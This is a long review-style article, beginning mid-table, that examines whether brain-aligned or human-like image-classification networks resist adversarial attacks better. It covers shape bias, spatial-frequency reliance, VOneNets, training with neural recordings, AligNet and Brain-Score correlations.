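| Backgrounds replaced | 58.6% | 65.1% |
| Noise, blur and similar damage | 82.3% | 85.5–85.8% |
| AutoAttack at 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The part-based networks relied more on shape and less on the background, and they handled damaged images better, but AutoAttack still fooled them every time. Their shape bias increased only slightly, so a network that relied almost entirely on shape might resist attacks better. A correlation between shape bias and robustness across networks would be weak evidence for that, because Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training itself increases shape bias.

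### The band of detail people use

People also differ from networks in the scale of detail they use. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured this by adding noise to images at one scale at a time. If noise at one scale stops people from recognising an object, they must have been relying on detail at that scale.

Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs with added noise into 16 categories. The researchers used four noise strengths and seven frequency bands, each one octave wide, so the highest frequency in a band was twice the lowest. For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%.

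People relied on a band of spatial frequencies only one octave wide, at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. In a 224-pixel photograph, these are wave patterns that repeat every four to eight pixels. Earlier experiments had found that people use a similarly narrow band to read letters. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 5.98 octaves wide, so noise too coarse or too fine to bother people still caused the networks to make mistakes.

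Networks with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape bias, and band width alone explained 29% of the variation in that bias. Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's band might also make it more robust, but their own data on adversarial training suggest the opposite. Among ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of this training, the more robust ones had wider bands, and one of them had the widest band of any network.

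Across these adversarially trained networks, the width, centre and sensitivity of the band together explained 66% of the variation in robustness. But there were only ten networks, each trained at a different strength, and three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variation among ten networks by chance. The attack budget of 0.1, more than six times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, would also hide small differences among the weaker networks.

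### Training networks to use that band

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the idea directly, first on ten networks, most of which they had trained partly to match human brain recordings. They used the spatial frequencies in successful attacks on each network to estimate which frequencies it relied on. Networks that relied more on the band humans use were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Reliance on the lowest frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image, also correlated with robustness, at 0.87.

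Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour one band or the other, without using brain recordings. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomised the phase of the frequencies outside the chosen band. Phase determines where a wave's peaks fall, so this left the strength of each frequency unchanged but destroyed the shapes formed outside the band. Only the chosen band still showed the object. The test images were not randomised. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on 50 ImageNet classes, and the attack was PGD with budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

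| Frequencies favoured in training | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|
| Human band | Lower, and lower still with more altered images |
| Lowest frequencies | About the same or slightly higher |
| Human band and lowest frequencies | Lower |

The training did shift each network towards the intended band, so an ineffective method doesn't explain why the human band failed. Favouring low frequencies changed what the networks relied on far more than brain recordings had, but it improved robustness less. Shao and colleagues also tried the reverse, scrambling only the human band. This lowered robustness, but by less than scrambling the lowest frequencies did.

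The small benefit of low frequencies also depended on the method, disappearing when the team filtered out the other frequencies instead of scrambling them. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (2026), the team's conference abstract, states that no frequency bias improved robustness, but it describes experiments with filtering and added noise rather than phase scrambling.

The experiment is good evidence that the near-perfect correlation in the first ten networks was not causal, but it doesn't rule out every use of the human band. Shao and colleagues changed only the training images, and Crawford and colleagues found that a network can learn fragile features even from images made to contain robust ones. A network whose structure limits it to the human band might behave differently. Earlier work improved robustness by putting a fixed blurring layer in front of a network,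 although Shao and colleagues warn that such a layer also changes the gradients white-box attacks use.

Shao and colleagues also compared the networks with brain scans of a person looking at 1,000 photographs. The networks trained to favour certain frequencies were little or no closer than an ordinary network to the brain's pattern of similarities between images, while those trained on brain recordings were clearly closer in early and middle visual areas. Shao and colleagues suspect that the brain-trained networks are robust because of how they arrange images relative to one another, and that these networks' preference for certain frequencies is a by-product.

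## Does fitting a network to brain recordings help?

In a comparison by Shao and colleagues, brain-trained networks were more robust than ordinary ones, and the frequencies they relied on did not explain the difference. Researchers who use knowledge of the brain mainly either make the network's first layer a fixed model of early visual cortex or add a training loss that penalises the network when its activity doesn't match recordings from an animal or a person looking at the same photographs. Neither method trains on attacked images, so a gain would show that networks can become more robust without adversarial training.

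### A model of visual cortex as the first layer

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Its neurons respond to simple features, such as an edge at a particular angle. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, put a simulation of V1 in front of standard convolutional networks and called the results VOneNets. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the parts of the simulation:

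1. A bank of Gabor filters, which are small patches of parallel light and dark stripes, measures the contrast in each part of the image at various angles and scales. The designers draw the filters' settings at random from distributions measured in real neurons.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond to stripes in an exact position. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.
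3. A noise generator varies each response at random, by more when the response is stronger, as happens in real neurons.

Training adjusts only the later layers, so the first layer can't learn to detect fragile patterns. But the later layers can still build fragile features by adding up many small changes in the filters' outputs.

The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* calls the gain in robustness to attacks remarkable. It also reports that removing the high-frequency filters made such networks less robust to white-box attacks but more robust to blur. This is another sign that discarding fine detail is not enough to stop an attacker.

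The filters' settings also matter, at least for ordinary image damage. When *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) drew the settings uniformly from their possible ranges instead of from the biological distributions, robustness to damaged images fell by a relative 8.72%.

### The dispute over VOneNet's noise

The simulated noise makes VOneNets hard to test. Suppose 10,000 units in the first layer each have an average response of 4, with random variation of about 2. A perturbation that changes one unit's response by 0.1 is much smaller than this noise. But if an attacker changes all 10,000 responses by 0.1 and a later layer adds them up, the total changes by 1,000, while the independent noise in the total is only about 200. Noise can therefore make an attacker's estimate of the gradient very inaccurate while giving much less protection against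 a perturbation the attacker has found.

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which here means averaging the gradient over repeated samples of the noise.

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel surveyed a large collection of vision models but had to exclude all seven VOneNets because AutoAttack could not run on them. They attribute the failure to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated the robustness of these networks.

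That suspicion is reasonable, but being unable to run a test isn't evidence of a low score. RobustBench similarly excludes noisy VOneNets because their outputs vary. A convincing test would use a long adaptive attack that averages over the noise, then repeat everything with the noise switched off. If most of the robustness disappeared without the noise, the Gabor filters would explain little of it. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision* removed the noise generator from its VOneNets, so a noise-free version is practical. Until someone runs such a test, the robustness reported for VOneNets isn't comparable with the figures on RobustBench.

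### Matching the similarities in a mouse's brain

The second method keeps the network's structure but changes what it learns. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the V1 of awake mice while showing them 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each. They chose mice because genetic tools make such large recordings possible, although mice see much less sharply than people.

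Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and the mice saw most of the pictures only once. Similarities between pictures calculated from single viewings correlated at only 0.39 with those averaged over ten viewings. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses, taking account of the mouse's running speed and pupil position. Similarities calculated from its predictions correlated at 0.73 with the averaged ones.

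They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify grey CIFAR-10 images and, at the same time, to treat pairs of photographs as similar when the mouse's brain did:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{neural}}_{ij})\big]^2$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the responses to photographs $i$ and $j$, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the brain data. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so a gap between 0.90 and 0.99 gives a penalty of 1.38, while an equally wide gap between 0.10 and 0.19 gives a penalty of less than 0.01. Training therefore pushes the network hardest to match the similarity for pairs of photographs that produce nearly identical brain responses.

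The clearest benefit was against random noise. At the highest noise level, the brain-trained network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the ordinary one. Training on the raw recordings without the predictor did not produce the same improvement.

Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 test images that would fool a given network, and reported the median size of these changes. They used PGD for the ℓ∞ norm and a gradient-based version of the Boundary Attack for the ℓ2 norm.

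| Similarities used in training | Median ℓ∞ change | Median ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Features of another network (VGG) | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse data, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse data | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Using the mouse data raised the median ℓ∞ change needed to fool the network by 36%, but shuffled data, with similarities assigned to the wrong pairs of photographs, produced more than half of that gain. The resulting median of 0.0034 is less than one step in colour value (1/255), so the network would classify fewer than half of the images correctly against an attacker allowed to change each value by one step. Li and colleagues quote a median of 0.029 for adversarial training, more than eight times as large. They point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and targets the ℓ∞ norm, while their method only doubled the training time and helped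 under several norms.

Gradient masking is not a serious worry here. Li and colleagues argue against it by noting that attacks which limit the number of changed pixels worked equally well on all their networks. The tiny distances in the table are better evidence, because an attack with useless gradients would be unlikely to find so many changes smaller than one colour step.

It is less clear that the mouse recordings were necessary. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) compared photographs pixel by pixel and found that the resulting similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with those from Li's V1 predictors. It proposes using these pixel similarities in place of the recordings. If that works as well, much of the benefit comes from the simple rule that images with similar pixels should have similar representations, which researchers could impose without animal experiments.

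### Recordings from monkeys

Monkeys' visual systems are much closer to ours. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG-19 network to classify Tiny ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photographs, while also predicting the responses of neurons in monkey V1. The network became more robust to nine of 14 kinds of image damage, such as noise and blur, and the benefit grew with more recordings. But these tests used ordinary damage rather than adversarial attacks. The part-based networks also handled ordinary damage well, yet AutoAttack fooled them every time.

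In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (2022), Dapello and others moved to a later stage of the visual system, the inferior temporal cortex (IT). They aligned the late layers of CORnet-S, a network whose layers correspond to areas of the visual cortex, with recordings from IT. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) report in *Monkey upload* that the network became more robust to attacks, agreed better with people's behaviour, and was more similar to IT even for animals and images it had not trained on. The generalisation to new animals suggests that the network had learned something about monkeys' vision in general, not just the quirks of a few recorded neurons.

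Federer and others reported in 2020 that V1 recordings improved a network's accuracy and its tolerance of wrong training labels, but that random data with similar statistics helped about as much. Jain and colleagues say this is because V1 responds to small changes in the image, which makes its recordings noisy and a poor guide to what an object is.

Their own experiment aligned a small network, CORnet-Z, with V1, V4 and IT at once, using the CIFAR-100 dataset. They compared three ways of measuring the match between network and brain, testing each on 19 kinds of image damage. The best, a loss called VICReg, improved robustness to four kinds. The second improved it to two, and the third to none. Randomising the brain data made no difference to the second method's results. The network's accuracy on undamaged images was only about 45%, and the study did not include attacks, so it adds little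 to the case for brain data as a defence.

Other recent work also reports small effects or uses easy tests. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness* (2024) trained object-recognition networks using human EEG recordings and found small but consistent gains. *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness* uses a computational model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eyes and V1, to shape a network's gradients. Its ResNet-18 had 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 1/255, but FGSM is a single-step attack and 1/255 is an eighth of the usual perturbation size.

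### Guiding a network with human brain scans

The most detailed experiment with people is in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024). The ventral visual stream is the series of brain areas, starting with V1, that people use to recognise objects. According to one theory, each successive area makes the responses to one object more alike and easier to separate from the responses to others. If so, fitting a network to later areas should make it more robust than fitting it to earlier ones.

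The scans came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains high-resolution functional MRI of people looking at thousands of photographs. The main results use one person and 9,841 photographs, most of which that person saw three times. That is far too few to train an image classifier, so the researchers went through an intermediate step:

1. For each of seven brain regions, they trained a ResNet-18 to predict the scan from the photograph, using 8,859 photographs and keeping 982 for testing.
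2. They froze these seven predictors and used them to estimate how each region would respond to photographs the person had never seen.
3. They trained seven new ResNet-18s to classify photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Each had a second output layer, which learned to reproduce one predictor's estimates.
4. They removed the second output layer and attacked what was left.

For a photograph $x$ with label $y$, the training loss in step 3 is

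$$\ell\big(f^t(z),\,y\big) + \alpha\,\big\|f^n(z) - g(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the network's internal representation, $f^t$ and $f^n$ are the classification and brain-prediction layers, and $g(x)$ is the estimated brain response.

Four control networks lacked correct brain guidance. One had no second layer, and another learned to match an untrained predictor with random weights. The last two used the V1 and TO predictors' estimates for a different photograph from the one the network was classifying.

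The four controls were about equally easy to fool with PGD, and all seven guided networks were harder to fool. The table orders the regions by the size of this improvement. The noise ceiling is the share of the variation in the scans that is due to the photographs rather than measurement noise.

| Region | What it is known for | Gain in robustness | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Simple local features | Smallest | 31% |
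| V2 | Simple local features | About the same as V1 | 30% |
| V4 | Intermediate features | Larger | 32% |
| LO | Object shape | Larger still | 29% |
| VO | Objects | Above LO | 32% |
| PHC | Scenes | Above LO | 30% |
| TO | Motion and three-dimensional shape | Largest | 43% |

The networks ranked in the same order under FGSM, DeepFool and AutoAttack, and when their features were used to write captions instead of labels. The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller but followed the same pattern. Once the second layer is removed, a guided network is an ordinary ResNet-18, without the randomness and unusual components that make VOneNets hard to test.

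TO's first place is a little suspicious because the region is better known for processing motion than for recognising objects, and its scans were much cleaner than those of the other regions. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that data quality may explain its lead. They repeated the experiment with three more people. The exact order varied, but later regions consistently helped more than early ones, even in people whose V1 and V2 scans were cleaner. Data quality may therefore determine which late region ranks first, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between early and late regions.

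The result also varies very little between training runs. In their 2026 paper on spatial frequency, Shao and colleagues attacked five separately trained copies of each network with budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

### How large is the gain?

The order of the regions is much clearer than the size of the gain. The main figure shows each network's accuracy under attack divided by its accuracy on clean images, because Shao and colleagues were interested in the improvement rather than the absolute level. This can make a network look better than another even though it gets fewer attacked images right. For example, a network that falls from 60% to 33% scores 55%, while one that falls from 80% to 40% scores 50%.

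In their 2024 talk *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues put the largest increase in accuracy at 22%. If this refers to the adjusted scores, the actual increase is smaller. For a network with 80% clean accuracy, 22 points on the adjusted scale would be 17.6 points of actual accuracy.

None of the 16 networks in the 2024 paper had adversarial training, so there is no direct comparison at the same budget. The same adjustment allows a rough one. The leading ImageNet network on RobustBench classifies 78.80% of clean images correctly and 62.12% at 4/255, which gives an adjusted score of 79%. The network of Wang and colleagues scores 85%. Both choose among 1,000 classes, while Shao's networks choose among only 50. A gain of 22 points would bring a guided network to 79% only if the unguided ResNet-18 already scored 57% at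 4/255, which is far beyond what ordinary networks manage. Brain guidance is therefore nowhere near a replacement for adversarial training. It might still be a useful addition, as Li and colleagues suggested for their own method in 2019, but testing that requires comparing adversarial training with and without brain data.

### Do smoother loss surfaces explain it?

A network's loss surface is smooth if the loss changes slowly as the image changes. An attacker may then have to change the image more to change the label, as with networks designed to limit how fast their scores change. To measure smoothness, Shao and colleagues used PGD to find an adversarial image near each photograph and recorded the length of the loss gradient there. The guided networks were smoother than the controls, and the order of smoothness matched the order of robustness, except that networks guided by V2 were slightly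 less smooth than those guided by V1.

One much simpler way to smooth a network is weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises large weights. Shao and colleagues trained five more networks with different amounts of weight decay, chosen to cover a similar range of smoothness to the guided networks. More weight decay also made these networks more robust to PGD, so smoothness seems to account for some robustness without any brain data.

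Shao and colleagues ran a transfer attack, computing perturbations on the network without guidance and testing them on the others. At the same level of smoothness, the guided networks classified the perturbed images correctly more often than those with weight decay. The researchers conclude that smoothness alone can't explain the benefit of brain data.

The conclusion holds for transfer attacks but may not hold for white-box attacks. A transferred perturbation works best on networks similar to the one it was made for, and the weight-decay networks had representations much like those of the unguided network. The guided networks had different representations, so they could resist transferred perturbations just because their weak spots were elsewhere. A white-box attacker would search for those weak spots directly. To find out whether guidance makes networks more robust or only moves their weak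 spots, researchers would have to compare guided and weight-decay networks of equal smoothness under PGD or AutoAttack.

Smoothness is also an imperfect measure. Halving all of a network's scores makes them change half as fast, but also halves the correct class's lead, so the decision boundary doesn't move.

Brain guidance also strengthened the networks' shape bias much more than weight decay did, especially when the guidance came from a late region. Brain guidance therefore does more than smooth the network, although a stronger shape bias doesn't in itself make a network robust.

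### Does the guidance have to come from a brain?

The two controls with mismatched photographs are weaker than they look. If each training step pairs a photograph with the brain response to a randomly chosen one, the network can't predict the response from the photograph it sees. The best it can do is output the average response every time, which teaches it almost nothing. The controls therefore rule out the idea that any extra loss with brain-like values will help, but not the idea that any second, meaningful description of the photograph will.

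A better control would replace the brain predictor with an equally informative network that was not fitted to brain recordings. Li and colleagues came closest to this with their VGG features, which increased the median ℓ∞ change by a third as much as the mouse data did. Huang and colleagues later improved adversarially trained classifiers by matching their features to those of a diffusion model, so useful guidance can come from sources other than brain recordings.

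Training a network to match predicted brain responses also constrains it only loosely. In Shao's design, the second output layer only needs the brain's information to be somewhere in the network's representation. If a representation contains 400 brain-like features and 100 fragile ones, the second layer can ignore the fragile ones while the classification layer uses them. Li and colleagues chose to match similarities because a flexible output layer can hide large differences between the network's representation and the brain's. But even their method only compares responses to ordinary photographs. The predictors are also neural networks with no adversarial training, so their estimates may change when an attacker alters an image slightly, even though a person's perception would not.

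The paper's 2025 revision, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, examines which properties of the brain data matter for robustness. It analyses the full set of brain responses to each category of picture, such as dogs. In later regions, these sets were more compact and easier to separate with a flat boundary. The guided networks inherited both properties, and how strongly they did so predicted their gain in robustness.

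Shao and colleagues then trained networks to copy only this coarse arrangement of the categories, not the responses to individual photographs. This reproduced the pattern of larger gains from later regions "qualitatively", so it is unclear how much of the full gain it recovered. If the gains come from compact, well-separated categories, designers may be able to train for them directly, without brain recordings.

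## Across many models, do the more human-like ones resist attacks better?

The brain-guided experiments trained a few small networks and compared them. Researchers can also score hundreds of existing networks for human likeness and robustness, and check whether the two scores rise together. Such a survey covers many more designs than a single experiment. But the networks also differ in size, data and training method, and any of these could affect both scores.

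### Scoring a network against human judgements

Researchers often measure representational alignment with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. To get a network's answer, they take its list of activations for each picture and calculate the dot product of each pair of lists, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The pair with the highest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

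Suppose the pictures show a lizard, a dog and a lettuce, and the network has only two activations, one for "animal" and one for "green". The lizard produces (2, 3), the dog (3, 0) and the lettuce (0, 4). The dot product is 12 for lizard and lettuce, 6 for lizard and dog, and 0 for dog and lettuce, so the network's odd one out is the dog, whereas most people would pick the lettuce. Doubling the "animal" activation raises the dot product for lizard and dog to 24 and leaves the others unchanged, which makes the lettuce the odd one out. Real networks have this problem too. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that an ordinary vision transformer represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

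The network's score is the share of triplets on which it picks the same answer as people. Guessing would score 33%. On THINGS, a large set of such judgements, the ceiling is about 67% because people often disagree. In another version of the test, people rate how similar two pictures are, and researchers correlate these ratings with the network's similarity scores.

### An argument from information theory

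Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a theoretical reason why alignment should help a network learn from few examples. They imagine a teacher describing a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cat or to the truck?". Each answer carries one bit of information. If teacher and student disagree about a share ε of such comparisons, each answer is in effect a bit sent over a noisy line that flips it with probability ε. The useful information per answer is then

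$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon),$$

and the student needs about $1/C$ times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one. With 10% disagreement, that is 1.9 times as many. With 40% it is 34 times as many, and with 50% the answers are useless. But at 90% disagreement the figure is 1.9 again, because the student can simply reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relation, in which students with very high or very low alignment learn faster than those in between.

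Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 ImageNet networks, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The networks learned the CIFAR-100 classes from one to 80 examples per class. The most aligned networks did best, and the least aligned did better than those near the average. This fits the predicted U-shape only loosely, because the bottom of the U is at 50% agreement in the theory, but the statistical test put it at the average alignment of the 491 networks, which may not be 50%.

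The paper also offers a proof that better-aligned networks are more robust on average. The proof defines an adversarial example as the object on which the network and a person disagree about the most comparisons, and treats each disagreement as an independent random event. Under that assumption, the worst object is barely worse than a typical one. If a network disagrees with people about 10% of the time, and each object involves 10,000 comparisons, even the worst of a million objects would have a disagreement rate of only about 11.5%. But errors in real attacks aren't independent, and assuming they are rules out the gap between average and worst-case behaviour that makes adversarial examples a problem.

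### The photographs in ImageNet-A

Sucholutsky and Griffiths used accuracy on the ImageNet-A dataset as a practical test of the networks' robustness. They measured alignment by two kinds of correlation with people's similarity ratings and by agreement with people on comparisons between three images. The table shows the average accuracy of three groups of five networks.

| Alignment with people | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Three-image comparisons |
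|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest | 59.9% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Five nearest the average | 10.3% | 12.3% | 18.4% |
| Five lowest | 30.9% | 21.8% | 30.0% |

The most aligned networks did much better than the rest, but the least aligned again beat those with average alignment. Across all 491 networks, the correlation between alignment and accuracy on ImageNet-A was only 0.20 to 0.28 after correcting for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Alignment therefore explained about 4–8% of the remaining variation.

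*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. The researchers downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and deleted any that a pair of ResNet-50 networks could classify. They then limited how often the same confusion appeared and picked out clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, the networks misclassified 8,925, and the researchers kept 80. Another network, DenseNet-121, classified about 2% of the full set correctly, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%.

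Many of the mistakes come from relying on the background or colour and texture, for example by associating snow with shovels. A network that represents objects more as people do could well avoid some of them. But nobody searched for changes that would fool the particular network being tested, so a high score doesn't show that the network would resist an attacker who can search for them.

Adversarial training can improve one kind of robustness while reducing another. It is the most reliable defence against optimised attacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet networks in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They found that, for a given architecture, adversarial training made networks harder to attack but less accurate on most sets of unusual images.

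The first version of Sucholutsky and Griffiths's paper said that highly aligned models were more robust to "adversarial attacks". The published abstract says "natural adversarial attacks", which is more accurate but could still mislead a reader who doesn't know how ImageNet-A was made.

### AligNet

A survey of existing networks can't show that alignment causes better performance. Muttenthaler's team therefore took existing networks and made them more aligned. The obstacle was data. THINGS has 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from 12,340 people, but they cover only 1,854 images, and networks trained directly on them overfitted. The team used a second network to extend the judgements to ImageNet:

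1. Take a large network trained on images and captions, and learn a linear transformation of its activations that makes its odd-one-out choices match people's. This raised its agreement on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling.
2. Use this "teacher" to sort the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters.
3. Build ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
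4. Record the teacher's probability for each possible answer.
5. Train other networks, the "students", to give similar probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The probabilities come from a softmax over the three dot products, each divided by a constant τ. A larger τ makes the probabilities more even. With τ = 10, the original lizard example gives 54% for lizard and lettuce, 30% for lizard and dog, and 16% for dog and lettuce. By matching these probabilities, the student learns which judgements are close as well as which answer is best.

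The method, called AligNet, made the networks much more human-like. On triplets of unrelated objects, an ordinary vision transformer matched the majority human choice 36% of the time, compared with 66–69% for the AligNet networks. Individual people matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose for every network in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

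In the *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues test robustness only on fixed sets of images and report no results for PGD, AutoAttack or any other attack that searches for a perturbation. They compare AligNet with adversarial training in the supplement to the preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), but again only on fixed sets. On ImageNet-A, a vision transformer scored 11.3% with ordinary training, 8.8% with adversarial training and 15.2% with AligNet. The first two figures come from Liu's study, so the starting networks may differ. The comparison shows that AligNet helps with difficult photographs, but it is not evidence that AligNet can replace adversarial training as a defence.

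There is also little reason to expect AligNet to stop small perturbations. Its training compares whole, unaltered photographs and does not teach the network to represent a photograph and a slightly altered copy in the same way. One test in the preprint is closer to this problem. It measures whether networks agree with people about how similar small distorted image patches look, and AligNet changed the scores by less than two percentage points. However, the test used the networks' early layers, and AligNet mainly targets later ones.

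It is unclear how much of the gain on ImageNet-A comes from human judgements. In a control experiment, students learned from a teacher that had not been fitted to human judgements. These students gained most of the same benefit when learning from a single example per class, so much of AligNet's benefit on that task comes from copying a stronger network. The human-aligned teacher added a small but consistent improvement.

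### Brain-Score and AutoAttack

Hoak and colleagues did run optimised attacks. They measured human likeness with Brain-Score, a platform that scores vision networks on many separate benchmarks, in three categories:

- Neural benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from visual areas of the brain, either by predicting the recordings or by comparing patterns of similarity between images.
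- Behavioural benchmarks test whether a network makes the same choices and mistakes as people.
- Engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on ordinary, distorted or unusual images, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a network is human-like.

The platform offered 240 networks. The team removed those that didn't suit ImageNet or couldn't run under the attack, including the seven VOneNets, which left 144. They averaged each network's scores on 105 benchmarks by category and compared the averages with the network's accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each category's average explained.

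| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Even the 9.4% for neural alignment corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31. At 1/255, none of the three relations was statistically significant.

These budgets are very small: the largest is a quarter of RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, and saving a picture with the usual 256 levels per colour would erase a change of 0.25/255. Hoak's team chose them because most ordinary networks score zero at standard budgets, which would leave little variation to explain. The choice is sensible, but it means that alignment predicted robustness best when the attacks were too weak to matter in practice.

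At tiny budgets, robust accuracy also depends heavily on clean accuracy. If an attack fools two networks on half the images each normally gets right, the one with 80% clean accuracy has 40% robust accuracy and the one with 60% has 30%, even though both resist the attack equally well. This may explain why the engineering benchmarks did best at 0.25/255. Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for clean accuracy, but Hoak and colleagues do not report doing so.

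The results also depend on which networks are in the sample. In an earlier version of the study, with 118 networks and 106 benchmarks, the neural average explained up to 13%, the behavioural average up to 7.1% and the engineering average up to 27%. The neural relation was significant at all three budgets.

### Which benchmarks predicted robustness?

Hoak and colleagues also examined all 105 benchmarks separately, because averages can hide useful ones. At the largest budget, the neural benchmark that correlated most positively with robustness measured how well a network predicts responses to natural textures in V2, the visual area after V1. Among the engineering benchmarks, the best predictors measured shape bias. Neural benchmarks based on human brain scans tended to have the most negative correlations in their group, and many behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness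 at the two larger budgets. The researchers conclude that robust networks rely more on shape and process texture more like biological vision does, and suggest training networks to do better on the benchmarks that measure these traits.

The 105 benchmarks and three budgets gave 315 correlations. If none were real, about 16 would still pass the usual 5% significance test. Chance probably doesn't explain the strongest results, because the largest of 105 random correlations across 144 networks would typically be about 0.23, and the scale of the team's chart runs to 0.4. But even a correlation of 0.4 explains only 16% of the variation.

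Training method is a more serious problem. The sample includes some adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training increases both robustness and shape bias. Suppose ten of the 144 networks were adversarially trained and have 50% robust accuracy and an average shape bias of 40%, while the other 134 have 0% robust accuracy and an average shape bias of 20%. If shape bias varies within each group with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the overall correlation between shape bias and robustness is about 0.45, even though the two are unrelated within each group.

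The team also plotted the networks so that those with similar benchmark scores were close together. The robust networks formed a tight cluster, while the fragile ones were mostly scattered. Hoak and colleagues take this as strong evidence that particular kinds of alignment lead to robustness. But the robust networks could equally have clustered because similar adversarial training gave them similar scores. Repeating the analysis separately for ordinary and adversarially trained networks would help to settle this. In the experiment with controversial stimuli, which compared only robust classifiers, the more robust ones were not significantly closer to people.

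### Can alignment scores tell networks apart?

A weak correlation could also mean that the alignment scores are poor measures. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video networks with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. For most visual areas, several networks scored within statistical uncertainty of the best one. These networks had learned very different tasks, such as filling in missing parts of videos, matching images with captions, and reconstructing scenes in three dimensions. The best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, which leaves little room for the score to separate them.

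One proposed test of how well a network matches the brain is stricter than the ordinary score. It relies on the fact that each visual area resembles some areas more than others, in a pattern that is very stable from person to person. A network layer that matches V1, for example, should also match the other areas to the same relative degrees as another person's V1 does. Even top-ranked networks often failed this test, and networks with equivalent ordinary scores got very different results. Nobody has yet checked whether the stricter score predicts robustness.

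*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) offers an explanation for the similar scores. It compared networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found that the parts of a network's representation that best match the brain are those that nearly all networks share. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Because the score barely changes when the rest of the representation is discarded, it can't show whether the rest contains patterns that an attacker could exploit. The weak correlations in Hoak's study are therefore good evidence that current alignment scores predict robustness poorly, but much weaker evidence that more human-like representations wouldn't help.
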